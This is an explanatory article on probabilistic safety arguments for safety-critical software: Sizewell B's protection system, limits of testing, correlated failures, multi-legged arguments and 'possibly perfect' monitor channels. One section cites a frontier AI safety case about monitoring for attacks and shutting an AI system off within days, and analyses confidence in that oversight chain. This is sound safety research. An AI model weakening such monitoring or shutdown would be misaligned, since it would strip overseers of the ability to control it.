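# Two-legged safety arguments and "possibly perfect" software: the work of the Centre for Software Reliability

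## The Sizewell B reactor and the limits of testing

Sizewell B is a nuclear power plant on the east coast of England. Its protection system, the equipment that shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong, was the first in a British power reactor to rely on software. In the early 1990s regulators, engineers and academics argued over how far to trust that software. The argument led to a line of research that uses probability theory to work out how much confidence a safety claim about a program deserves.

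Much of the research came from the Centre for Software Reliability at what is now City St George's, University of London. Bev Littlewood, a statistician, founded the Centre in 1983 and, according to the IEEE Computer Society's profile *Bev Littlewood*, sat on the UK's Nuclear Safety Advisory Committee throughout the controversy. Robin Bloomfield is a professor at the Centre and a founding partner of Adelard, an engineering consultancy. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International in California, worked with Littlewood on systems with two channels.

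Two separate systems can stop the reactor at Sizewell B. The primary protection system runs on about 100,000 lines of software, which Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, call quite complex for a safety-critical system. Its functions include testing its own hardware. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less, and needs no software. Either can bring the reactor to a safe state alone, which makes the pair a 1-out-of-2 system. But according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1989), the record of the UK Parliament, the primary system was designed against all faults and the secondary covered only "the less unlikely faults".

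The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, then the regulator, had to decide whether the operator, Nuclear Electric, could load fuel. A minister said it would not allow this until it had approved a safety case for the complete protection system (Hansard, 1990). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the software, the inspectorate wanted excellence of production, an independent assessment of the design and comprehensive testing (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). The case for the primary system's software was a two-legged argument, meaning two separate lines of argument for the same claim. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes one such pairing, in which one leg draws on the quality of the design process and the other on direct evaluation of the finished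 product. Littlewood and David Wright, another colleague at the Centre, later analysed formally how much a second leg adds.

### The numbers in dispute

Engineers state the requirement for a protection system as a probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails on a randomly selected occasion when it has to act. The whole protection system at Sizewell B needed a pfd of 1 in 10 million. Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, recounts how the parties divided this between two systems. At first the software-based primary system had to achieve 1 in 10,000 and the hard-wired secondary system 1 in 1,000. The regulators were not confident enough in 1 in 10,000 for the software but would accept 1 in 1,000. The plant got its licence once assessors judged the secondary system to be ten times better than they had thought, at 1 in 10,000, so that the two figures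 still multiplied to 1 in 10 million.

Littlewood thought the regulators were honest and extremely competent, but their reasoning bothered him. They seemed to have some confidence in the stronger claim, though not enough, so they fell back on a weaker claim and treated it as true. He wondered how confident they were in each figure and how they had accounted for the remaining doubt.

In this literature, confidence is an assessor's probability that a claim is true, and doubt is one minus confidence. Someone who is 90% confident that a pfd is below 1 in 1,000 has 10% doubt. Since the pfd is itself a probability, there are two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance in the world, which no amount of study removes. Nobody can predict the next toss of a coin, even knowing that the chance of heads is exactly one half, and whether the next demand will cause a failure is uncertain in the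 same way. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance about the world. If the coin may be bent, the chance of heads is also unknown, but this uncertainty shrinks as the tosses accumulate. Confidence and doubt measure epistemic uncertainty about the true value of the pfd.

### What a test without failures can prove

The obvious way to learn about a system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is to run it on many realistic demands. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, describe such a test on an unnamed reactor that is plainly Sizewell B. The utility volunteered the test, which was not part of the licensing process, as that rested on qualitative arguments. A simulator would generate 5,000 demands, statistically representative of real operation, and the primary system had to handle every one correctly.

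The figure of 4,603 demands comes from a probability calculation. If the pfd is p and demands are independent, the chance of completing n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and n = 4,603, this is about 0.01. A system with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 or worse therefore has at most a 1% chance of passing, so statisticians report a pass as 99% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 1,000.

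Strictly, that statement is about how often such a test misleads. To get a probability that the claim is true, an assessor must start with a belief about the pfd and use Bayes' rule to update it on the evidence. Littlewood and Wright start from a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n demands without failure, the doubt about the claim "the pfd is below p" is then (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹, so 4,602 demands are enough, one fewer than the first method requires.

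The same record supports other claims at other levels of confidence. Littlewood's examples are 90% confidence that the pfd is below 1 in 2,000, and 50% confidence that it is below about 1 in 6,700. A claim about the pfd therefore means little without a stated level of confidence.

If the system fails during the test, the engineers must repair it and start again, because no regulator will license a system with a known fault. Any system will eventually pass if it can retake the same test without limit, so Littlewood and Wright's rule takes the earlier failure into account when setting the next test. After a failure on the 1,000th demand, the repaired system must complete 5,635 further demands without failure. After a failure on the first demand the figure is 6,634, and after one on the 4,602nd it is only 2,033. The rule still does not allow for the possibility that the repair introduces a new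 and worse fault.

All these figures assume that the simulated demands match the real ones and that the test oracle, meaning whatever judges the system's responses, can always tell a correct response from a wrong one. Even if both assumptions hold, a pass leaves 1% doubt about the claim. If the claim is false, the true pfd could be anywhere between 1 in 1,000 and certain failure. Littlewood and Wright call it "dangerously misleading" to treat the pfd as 1 in 1,000 once the system has passed.

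### Targets beyond the reach of testing

By the standards of safety-critical software, 1 in 1,000 is a modest target. For critical systems on airliners, the usual figure is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood points out that if an aircraft has about 100 critical systems and is to suffer no more than one such failure in 10 million hours, each system must fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, note that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

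Testing cannot practically confirm a failure rate as low as 1 in a billion per hour. For 99% confidence, the calculation used for Sizewell B requires about 4.6 billion hours without failure, or some 525,000 years on a single copy. Butler and Finelli of NASA, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a 1 in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met that target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies on test at once, the average wait would still be 114 years. Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait drops to 1.3 years on a single copy. The exception does not apply to flight control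 software, which takes in ten or more inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. If an observer with no prior opinion has watched a program run for t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it will run for a further t hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. To have even odds that the program will run for a further billion hours without failure, the observer must already have watched it do so for a billion hours.

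Other kinds of evidence do not make up for the limits of testing. Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. After 40 failures in one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. A developer's good record is also weak evidence. If we know nothing beforehand about a method's success rate and it then succeeds in all of n projects, its chance of succeeding in the next is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 11 in 12 after ten projects.

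Faster computers have raised the limit on what testing can show, but have not removed it. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject and accepted that emulators make far longer tests feasible. Doubts about the test equipment and the oracle then matter more than the number of demands. The two also said they had never set a fixed numerical ceiling on what anyone can claim, though some readers had supposed so. Requirements had meanwhile tightened, and the protection system of the proposed UK EPR, a newer reactor design, needed a pfd of 1 in a billion, a hundred times stricter than Sizewell B's. ONR (2024), the present UK nuclear regulator, says testing still plays "a significant role" in the safety justification of the protection system at Hinkley Point C, where the EPR is now under construction.

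### Why the pfds of two channels do not multiply

No feasible test can establish a very small pfd directly, but a system can be built from two channels that are each tested to a modest level. If the channels fail independently, so that the failure of one on a given demand doesn't change the chance that the other fails, the system's pfd is the product of theirs. Two independent channels with a pfd of 1 in 1,000 each would make a system with a pfd of 1 in a million.

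John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in an experiment published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random test cases, so that a shared set would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared every output with that of a trusted reference program.

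Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) calculates that independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced shared failures on about 127 inputs. The test statistic was 100.51, far above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

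Some of the shared mistakes were ordinary. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by computing the angle they form, which must be either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the second case. Programs from the two universities also had failures in common, so a shared classroom does not explain them.

The programs were short, at most 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other applications. Some advocates of multi-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused them of misstating what it had done. The finding has held up. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students.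 They counted 429 coincident failures among 48 versions, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently.

Why should people who never spoke to one another fail on the same inputs? Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee offered an explanation in 1985, and Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended it in 1989. Some demands are harder than others. Write θ(x) for the difficulty of demand x, the chance that a program written by a given process will fail on it. A channel's pfd is the average of θ over all the demands that the system may meet. If channel A fails, the demand was probably a hard one, and so channel B is more likely than usual to fail too. Littlewood and Rushby give the result for a 1-out-of-2 system:

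system pfd = pfd_A × pfd_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The last term is the covariance of the two difficulties. It is positive when the demands that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B.

Suppose the two channels' programs are as independent as a project manager could make them. Suppose also that 99% of demands are so easy that neither channel ever fails on them, and that on the remaining 1% each channel fails one time in ten, independently of the other. Each channel then has a pfd of 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Both fail together with probability 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. This is a hundred times the product of the two pfds, and nearly all of it is covariance.

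In theory the covariance can be negative, if the demands that are hard for one channel tend to be easy for the other. The probability that both channels fail is then lower than the product of their individual failure probabilities. In *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) say they know of no way to claim this with high confidence for a particular system.

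A second channel is still useful. In the illustration, the pair is ten times better than either channel alone. Ron and his co-workers also found a gain: single versions averaged 387 failures in a million inputs, while voting trios averaged 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. If the versions had failed independently, the average for a trio would have been below one. But these are averages over many combinations, and a regulator has to judge one system. That requires knowing the covariance, which Littlewood and Povyakalo think is as hard to measure directly as the pfd of the whole system.

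At Sizewell B, a primary system with a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 and a secondary with 1 in 10,000 together meet the required 1 in 10 million only if the covariance is zero or negative. A covariance of one in a million would make the system's failure probability eleven times the target. Littlewood and Rushby avoided this problem by asking how likely the simple channel is to contain any fault at all, rather than how often it fails.

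## Two arguments for one claim

Safety assessors ask for a second argument in case the first is wrong, much as engineers add a second channel to a protection system in case the first fails. Assessors had done this for years, at Sizewell B and elsewhere, without any theory of how much the second argument adds. Bloomfield and Littlewood began to develop one in *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003) and revised it in 2004.

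Bloomfield and Littlewood found that the pairings in use differed widely. A British military standard suggested a logical proof alongside a statistical test. A civil aviation standard paired a potentially complex argument with a deliberately simple one. In some cases, two teams just analysed the same evidence without talking to each other.

### What a single leg can support

An argument leg consists of a claim, evidence, and the assumptions under which the evidence supports the claim. For a test like the one at Sizewell B, the claim is a pfd below 1 in 1,000, the evidence is 4,603 demands without a failure, and the assumptions are that the simulated demands are independent and match real ones. The doubt that remains if the assumptions hold is written *a*, here 1%, and the probability that they are false is written *p*.

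If the assumptions are false, the test may show nothing at all, so Bloomfield and Littlewood take the worst case and treat the claim as false too. The claim can then fail in two ways. Either the assumptions hold and the evidence misleads anyway, or the assumptions are false. Adding the two probabilities gives a bound:

doubt ≤ a(1 − p) + p

If a and p are both 1%, the doubt is about 2%, twice what the test result alone suggests. More testing reduces a but not p. If p is 10%, no test of this kind, however long, can bring the bound on doubt below 10%.

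### Adding a second leg

Now suppose there are two statistical legs, each with the same a and the same p. Write r for the probability that both sets of assumptions are false. In that case the claim again counts as false. If only one set holds, the argument reduces to the leg that rests on it, and the doubt is a. If both sets hold, two sound legs should be worth at least as much as one, so the doubt is at most a. At least one leg is sound with probability 1 − r, which gives:

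doubt ≤ a(1 − r) + r

This is the bound for a single leg with r in place of p. Bloomfield and Littlewood's derivation contains a slip. It starts from a special case in which the two sets of assumptions are never both true. Each set would then have to be false with a probability of at least 50%, but their examples put p at 10%. The premise that two sound legs are worth at least as much as one, which they use later in the paper, gives the same bound without the contradiction.

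If a and p are both 10%, one leg gives 81% confidence. A second leg raises this to 85.5% if r is 5%, and to 89.1% if r is 1%, as it would be if the assumptions were independent. If r is 10%, whenever one set of assumptions is false, the other is too, so the second leg adds nothing. Even if r is zero, the figure is only 90%, because the bound treats two sound legs as no better than one. If two sound legs made the claim certain, independent assumptions would give 97.2%, but Bloomfield and Littlewood think that premise may be unrealistically optimistic.

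Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, ask whether money is better spent on a second leg or on a longer test. The bounds give a partial answer. Doubling a test from about 2,300 demands to 4,600 cuts *a* from 10% to 1%. That raises a single leg from 81% to 89.1%, the same as adding a second leg with *r* at 1%. Further testing can add less than one percentage point, whereas two legs that each include the longer test would reach 98%. A second leg is therefore worth most when the doubt comes mainly from the assumptions rather than the length of the test.

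### A test and a proof

The second leg can also be program verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its formal specification says. The claim is that the program contains no faults, which implies that its pfd is below 1 in 1,000. The main assumption is that the specification captures what the engineers required. If it does, the claim is certain, so a 10% chance that the specification is wrong means 90% confidence from this leg alone.

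This proof can be combined with the test leg that gave 81% confidence. The claim can then be false only if the specification is wrong and the test leg has also failed, because its assumptions are false or its evidence is misleading. If the two sets of assumptions are independent, the doubt is at most 10% × 19%, or 1.9%, so confidence is at least 98.1%.

Much of that gain depends on the two sets of assumptions being independent. If they are false together 5% of the time instead of 1%, the same reasoning gives 94.5%, and at 10% the test adds nothing to the proof.

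Bloomfield and Littlewood doubt that assumptions are independent, for the same reason that separately written programs do not fail independently. If an assessor learns that the test did not reflect real operation, the project evidently misunderstood something about the plant, and the people who misunderstood it may also have got the specification wrong. Bloomfield and Littlewood also point to physics, where researchers all over the world check and compete with one another. Yet for more than a century physicists were overconfident about the accuracy of their measurements of the speed of light and other constants.

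An assessor who knows where one leg is weak may be able to choose a second leg that is strong there. If this halves the chance that both sets of assumptions are false, from 1% to 0.5%, two statistical legs give 89.55% instead of 89.1%. Bloomfield and Littlewood describe an optimistic view that people understand the weaknesses of arguments better than those of system designs. If so, the claim that one leg is strong where the other is weak would be easier to believe than the same claim about two channels. However, each leg would have to rely less on assumptions and would therefore need more evidence to support the same conclusion.

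Evidence can also link the legs. A single test failure refutes the proof leg, because the proof was supposed to show that the software had no faults. The claim then has only the test leg to support it.

### When good news lowers confidence

In the bounds above, p and r stay fixed as the evidence comes in. Littlewood and Wright built a model in which evidence can also change an assessor's beliefs about the assumptions. It is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join uncertain quantities and each quantity has a table of its probabilities given the quantities that point to it. The network has six variables: the true pfd, whether the specification is correct, whether the test oracle is correct, the verification result, the test result, and whether the assessor accepts the claim. Twelve numbers describe the assessor's beliefs and the length of the test.

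Littlewood and Wright make two deliberately pessimistic assumptions in their model, that a program always passes verification against a wrong specification and that a faulty oracle never reports a failure. They also assume, less cautiously, that the simulated demands match real ones perfectly. They then study the case that matters most for licensing, in which the verification succeeds and the test produces no failures.

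In most of their examples the second leg reduces doubt about the claim, though sometimes not by much. In one, the specification and the oracle are each 80% likely to be correct, and there is a 10% chance that both are wrong. Doubt is 12% with the proof alone, 7.4% with the test alone and 6.2% with both. In another example, doubt is about 12% with either leg alone and 4.5% with both.

Littlewood and Wright print probabilities that make the two kinds of error in that second example negatively correlated, although they describe the correlation as positive. The specification and the oracle are both wrong 10% of the time, but would both be wrong 17.5% of the time if the errors were independent. If the correlation were positive and equally strong, their formula would give a doubt of about 9%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from legs that happen to offset each other's weaknesses.

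In the model, a favourable second leg can even lower confidence. In one example, the assessor starts 80% confident. A successful verification alone would raise this to 96.6%, and a clean test of 10,006 demands alone would raise it to 99.96%. Together they raise it only to 96.7%, so an assessor who has already seen the clean test becomes less confident on learning that the verification succeeded.

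This happens because the assessor was almost certain beforehand that the specification was correct and the program imperfect. Such a program has less than a 1% chance of passing verification against a correct specification, but is sure to pass against a wrong one. A pass is therefore evidence that the specification is wrong, and the assessor's probability that it is wrong rises from 0.04% to 3.7%. The assessor also thinks that a wrong specification usually comes with a wrong oracle, so the clean test becomes much weaker evidence too.

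A test without failures can even lower confidence if there is no second leg. In another example, 17,921 demands without a failure reduce confidence from 99.6% to 66.8%. A long run of successes may mean either that the program is good or that the oracle cannot recognise a failure.

Littlewood and Wright found these cases by numerical search and warn that the beliefs behind them may be unrealistic. Few experts would be as sure of a specification as the assessor in the two-legged example. They found no case in which adding a favourable test to a favourable verification lowered confidence, and they proved that this cannot happen in their model when the claim is that the program is perfect. A perfect program never fails a test, so a test without failures can only be evidence against the program being imperfect.

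### Multiplying doubts

Few assessors will build a twelve-parameter model for every step of a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) propose simpler rules in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*. In Assurance 2.0, their method for building and judging safety cases, assessors first check that the argument is logically sound and has survived attempts to refute it, and only then quantify their confidence in it.

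The rule for combining two diverse legs is to multiply their doubts. Each leg rules out some of the ways a claim could be false, and the remaining doubt comes from those that neither rules out. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the claim is that a program contains no unreachable code. Testing gives 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the legs are independent, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, and confidence is 99.5%. The combined test and proof followed the same rule, with doubts of 19% and 10%.

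If the legs are not independent, the rule can be badly wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of two legs at 49% each, which the rule combines into 74%. The true figure could be as low as 49%, if both legs rule out the same possibilities, or as high as 98%, if they rule out entirely different ones.

To allow for doubt about independence, they multiply the result by the assessor's confidence that the legs are diverse and independent enough. If that confidence is 90%, the 99.5% for unreachable code drops to 89.5%. They conclude that diversity adds little in such a case. But testing alone gave 95%, so the assessor would do better to leave out the static analysis.

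Multiplying by 90% gives no credit to the case where the legs are not independent, even though the testing leg still provides support in that case. Another of Bloomfield and Rushby's rules handles this better. With no assumption about independence, confidence is at least that of the stronger leg, which here is 95%. An assessor who uses 99.5% if the legs are independent and 95% if they are not gets 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%. Multiplying by 90% makes sense only for a condition whose failure would invalidate the whole step.

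Even the 95% figure depends on the assumption that adding a second leg never reduces confidence. In Littlewood and Wright's counterexample, the assessor's confidence fell from 99.96% to 96.7%. When the subclaims depend on each other in complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network instead of the simple rules.

### Steps that must all succeed

A claim can also have several subclaims that do not back each other up. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied an earlier version of Assurance 2.0 to an imaginary safety case for a highly capable AI system. One of its claims is that the company can detect a new type of cyberattack and take the system offline within seven days. Monitoring must detect the attack within one day, staff must revise the safety case within five days, and the company must then shut the system off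 within one day.

With illustrative inputs, confidence in the three steps is 48%, 81% and 56%. The steps form a chain, and if any one of them fails, the deadline may pass, so the confidences should be multiplied, which gives about 22%. Barrett and colleagues also include a condition that no time is lost between steps, and at 80% confidence this lowers the result to 17%. Multiplying the doubts instead, as if the three steps were diverse legs, would wrongly give 96%.

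Barrett and colleagues were concerned that the steps are not independent, because they share staff and a budget. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that the product is exact here, because each later subclaim already supposes that the earlier steps have worked. The subclaims are worded that way, but the percentages must be conditional too, so the 81% has to be confidence in the revision given that the monitoring has succeeded.

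The choice of rule can matter far more than the precision of the inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby apply their rules to three subclaims with confidences of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the subclaims relate | Rule | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Independent legs for the same claim | Multiply the doubts | 99.7% |
| Legs for the same claim, with no assumption of independence | Take the strongest leg | At least 90% |
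| Separate, equally important parts of the problem | Average the confidences | 85% |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| All must be true, with no assumption of independence | Add the doubts | At least 55% |

Long chains make high confidence very hard to reach. Each of the seven inputs in Barrett and colleagues' fragment would have to be about 99.3% certain to give 95% confidence in the claim, and a full safety case has many more inputs.

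### Objections to numerical confidence

Some safety researchers distrust attempts to quantify confidence in assurance arguments. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, reviewed twelve methods for NASA and found examples in which nine gave implausible answers. For the other three, they lacked a suitable worked example to build on. They also found very little evidence that any of the methods works in practice. Most proponents offered a single illustration with a plausible result. The exceptions were one experiment with 31 master's students and one survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods needed further validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

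One of their objections is that the overall result can hide weak points. If nineteen subclaims out of twenty are strong and one is very weak, many of the methods still report high confidence. Another objection is that the result can depend on how the author divides up the argument. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but if the author splits the stronger one into ten parts, each still at 95%, the average rises to 90.9%.

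Bloomfield and Rushby reply that neither problem threatens Assurance 2.0. They say an assessor would reject the very weak subclaim at the logical stage, before any calculation. They answer the second problem by saying that the parts of a real argument are seldom arbitrary, and that a tenth of a test campaign would not justify the same 95% as the whole.

The reply addresses those particular examples, but the 89.5% for unreachable code is similarly implausible, and it comes from an argument that had passed the logical stage. The reply also does not supply the controlled experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway asked for. Many practitioners remain unconvinced. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed numerical methods negatively and one viewed them positively. Bloomfield and Rushby use the numbers mainly to compare arguments and to decide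 where more evidence would be worth gathering.

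## Two channels, one of them possibly perfect

The secondary protection system at Sizewell B was so simple that it might have contained no design faults, but the licensing argument did not use that possibility. Assessors regarded their figure of 1 in 10,000 for its probability of failure as very conservative, and in effect relied on that caution to offset any tendency of the primary and secondary systems to fail together. Littlewood (2000), in *The use of proof in diversity arguments*, objected that nobody can tell whether the caution is enough without knowing how strong that tendency is.

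Littlewood proposed asking instead how likely the simple system is to be perfect. Software is perfect in this sense if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long it runs. This differs from correctness, because software that correctly meets its written specification can still cause an accident if the specification is wrong. A channel is possibly perfect if it is simple enough, and engineers have examined it closely enough, that perfection is believable but not certain. The chance that it is imperfect is its probability of non-perfection (pnp).

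According to Littlewood, a claim of perfection can be easier to believe than a claim of very high reliability because the two rest on different evidence. An engineer can support a failure rate of zero with logic, by keeping the program simple and proving that it does what it should. An engineer who claims a rate of 1 in a billion per hour admits that the program has faults, and needs an impossible amount of testing to show that they hardly matter.

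### Why the two probabilities multiply

Channel A is the complex one and channel B is the simple one. In 2000 Littlewood assumed that a failure of A and the imperfection of B were independent, and argued only that this was plausible. Littlewood and Rushby later derived the independence. Their derivation supposes that an assessor knows A's probability of failure on demand (pfd) and B's probability of non-perfection (pnp) exactly, and that a demand arrives at random.

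1. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state alone. If A succeeds, or if B is perfect, the system does not fail. It can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. An imperfect B might still handle this particular demand. As a worst case, assume that it never does so when A fails. The chance of a system failure is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. That chance equals the probability that B is imperfect, multiplied by the probability that A fails given that B is imperfect.
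4. Learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A fails on this demand, so the second of those probabilities is simply A's pfd.

The result is:

system pfd ≤ pfd_A × pnp_B

If channel A has a pfd of 1 in 1,000 and channel B has a pnp of 1 in 10,000, the system's pfd is at most the product of the two, 1 in 10 million, which was the target at Sizewell B. Unlike the product of two pfds, this bound needs no correction for covariance.

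Step 4 would not work if we used B's pfd instead of its pnp, because the two channels tend to fail on the same hard demands. Imperfection is a property of B across all demands, so knowing that B is imperfect does not help us predict whether a given demand is hard.

The argument also depends on the exact meaning of "perfect". Littlewood and Rushby considered replacing it with "has a valid proof of correctness", which is also a fact about the whole program. But a program with a valid proof can still fail if the specification is wrong, which would make step 1 false. B must also be able to act without waiting for A. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* notes that if B takes over only after some device has detected that A is failing, that device must be perfect too.

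The drawback of the result is the worst-case assumption in step 2, which gives an imperfect B no credit. In the illustration of two channels that fail only on the hardest 1% of demands, both fail together on 1 demand in 10,000. But B is certainly imperfect, so its pnp is 1 and the bound is 1 in 1,000, no better than A alone.

### When beliefs about the two numbers are linked

In practice, assessors know neither number. They have beliefs about both, and those beliefs may be linked. An assessor who sees A fail in testing may wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, and so become less sure that B is perfect.

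Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the project understood the plant. If it did, A's pfd is 1 in 10,000 and B's pnp is 1 in 1,000. If it did not, the figures are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. The assessor should multiply the two figures in each case and then average the products. That gives about 1 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the 10% chance that both figures are bad together. Averaging first gives about 1.1 in 1,000 for A and 1.1 in 100 for B, and multiplying those averages gives about 1.2 in 100,000, roughly an eighth of the correct figure.

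Littlewood and Rushby argue that an assessor's beliefs about A and B should be linked only by common-cause faults, which can defeat both channels, such as a wrong requirement or a faulty shared sensor. They see no reason for hard demands to link these beliefs. The assessor may notice that A fails more often on certain demands, but a machine-checked proof about B covers those demands as well as any others.

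Their remedy is to set aside a probability C that a common-cause fault exists. If it does, they assume the worst, which is that A fails on every demand and B is imperfect. If it does not, they treat the beliefs as independent and multiply the averages:

probability of system failure on a demand ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

Here P_A is the assessor's average value for A's pfd and P_B is the average value for B's pnp, both assuming there is no common-cause fault. Littlewood and Rushby illustrate the formula with 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for P_A and 1 in 100 for P_B. Multiplying P_A by P_B gives 1 in 100,000, so the total is about 2 in 100,000.

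Testing can feasibly establish the figure for A. Littlewood and Rushby chose a cautious figure for B because nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities. They based the figure for C on the British practice of setting claim limits. A claim limit is the lowest probability of failure that assessors will accept in a claim, however good the evidence looks. It is commonly 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 for a whole system, and guidance for the British civil nuclear industry recommends 1 in 100,000 for common-cause faults.

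C soon accounts for most of the total. If B's pnp improves tenfold, to 1 in 1,000, the total falls only to 1.1 in 100,000. If both channels reach 1 in 10,000, their product is 1 in 100 million, but the total is still just over 1 in 100,000, a hundred times too high for Sizewell B. Littlewood and Rushby think that an assessor could plausibly put genuine common-cause faults as low as 1 in 10 million, but even that would use up Sizewell B's whole allowance.

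They suggest this may mean that people should distrust claims of extreme reliability, especially those that need a tiny probability of common-cause faults. Or it may mean that the method is too crude, because C has to cover both real common-cause faults and any other link between the assessor's beliefs.

The formula can be crude, as the case of the assessor who is 90% sure that the project understood the plant shows. A misunderstanding of the plant is a common cause, so C should be 10%, and the formula then gives a failure probability of about 10%, when the correct figure was 1 in 10,000. If the assessor instead sets C to the claim limit of 1 in 100,000 and multiplies the overall averages, the total is about 2.2 in 100,000, less than a quarter of the correct figure. Setting C to about 9 in 100,000 would give the right answer, but the assessor can find that value only by working out how the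 beliefs are linked, which C was meant to make unnecessary.

### Multiply the claims and add the doubts

Littlewood and Povyakalo found a way to combine the channels without knowing anything about the link. The assessor makes one claim about each channel and states how much doubt remains. In their example, the assessor is 95% confident that A's pfd is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confident that B's pnp is below 1 in 100.

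If both claims are true, the system's pfd is below the product of their bounds, 1 in 10 million. The probability that at least one claim is false is at most 5% plus 5%, so the assessor can be at least 90% confident that the system's pfd is below that figure. This holds however the assessor's beliefs about the two claims depend on each other. The claims are hard to support, though. Testing alone would take about 300,000 demands without a failure to support the one about A.

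The same beliefs give a far worse figure for the probability that the system will fail on the next demand. This probability is the average of the system's pfd over everything the assessor thinks possible. Littlewood and Povyakalo's bound on it is about 0.05, or 1 in 20, which is 500,000 times the pfd in the confidence claim.

Both results are correct. The assessor has 5% doubt about each channel but has not said how bad the channel might be if the doubt is justified. The two doubts might coincide, leaving a 5% chance that A fails on every demand and B is imperfect. That possibility contributes 0.05 to the average, however good the system is otherwise. The 90% confidence claim is unaffected, because it puts no limit on the pfd in the cases where it is false.

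The worst case for confidence is also different from the worst case for the average pfd. Confidence in the system claim is lowest if the doubts about the two channels never coincide, because the claim can then be false in two separate ways. But in that case at least one channel's claim always holds, and the average pfd is at most about 5 in 10,000.

An assessor can close most of the gap by ruling out high values of both probabilities. If the assessor is also certain that A's pfd is below 1 in 1,000 and B's pnp is below 1 in 10, the bound on the average drops from 5 in 100 to about 5 in a million. Littlewood and Povyakalo print 1 in 100,000 for this example, twice what their formula gives.

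They also give a rule for assessors who multiply cautious figures and hope that the caution makes up for any link between the channels. The caution is enough if the assessor raises the average for each channel by at least one standard deviation before multiplying. For the assessor who is 90% sure that the project understood the plant, this gives about 1.6 in 10,000, safely above the correct 1 in 10,000.

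One of their other bounds does not hold. They start from the same two 95% claims, also assume that the assessor's average values for the pfd and the pnp are no higher than the figures claimed, and derive a bound of 2 in a million on the chance of failure. But an assessor with those beliefs could still assign a probability of 9 in a million to A always failing and B being imperfect, which alone exceeds the bound.

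### Monitors and false alarms

An aircraft in flight has to keep working, so it can't respond to a fault by shutting down as a reactor can. Engineers can instead pair a complex operational channel, which does all the work, with a simple monitor that raises an alarm when the channel breaks a safety rule. Other systems then ignore the faulty channel and take over its job. Aircraft guidelines already give credit for this design, suggesting that a system can meet the highest level of assurance, Level A, with a Level A monitor and an operational channel built only to Level C.

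Littlewood and Rushby extend their proof to such systems. A dangerous failure goes undetected only if the operational channel fails and the monitor is imperfect. Since the channel runs continuously, they use its failure rate instead of a pfd:

rate of undetected failures ≤ M + F_A × P_B

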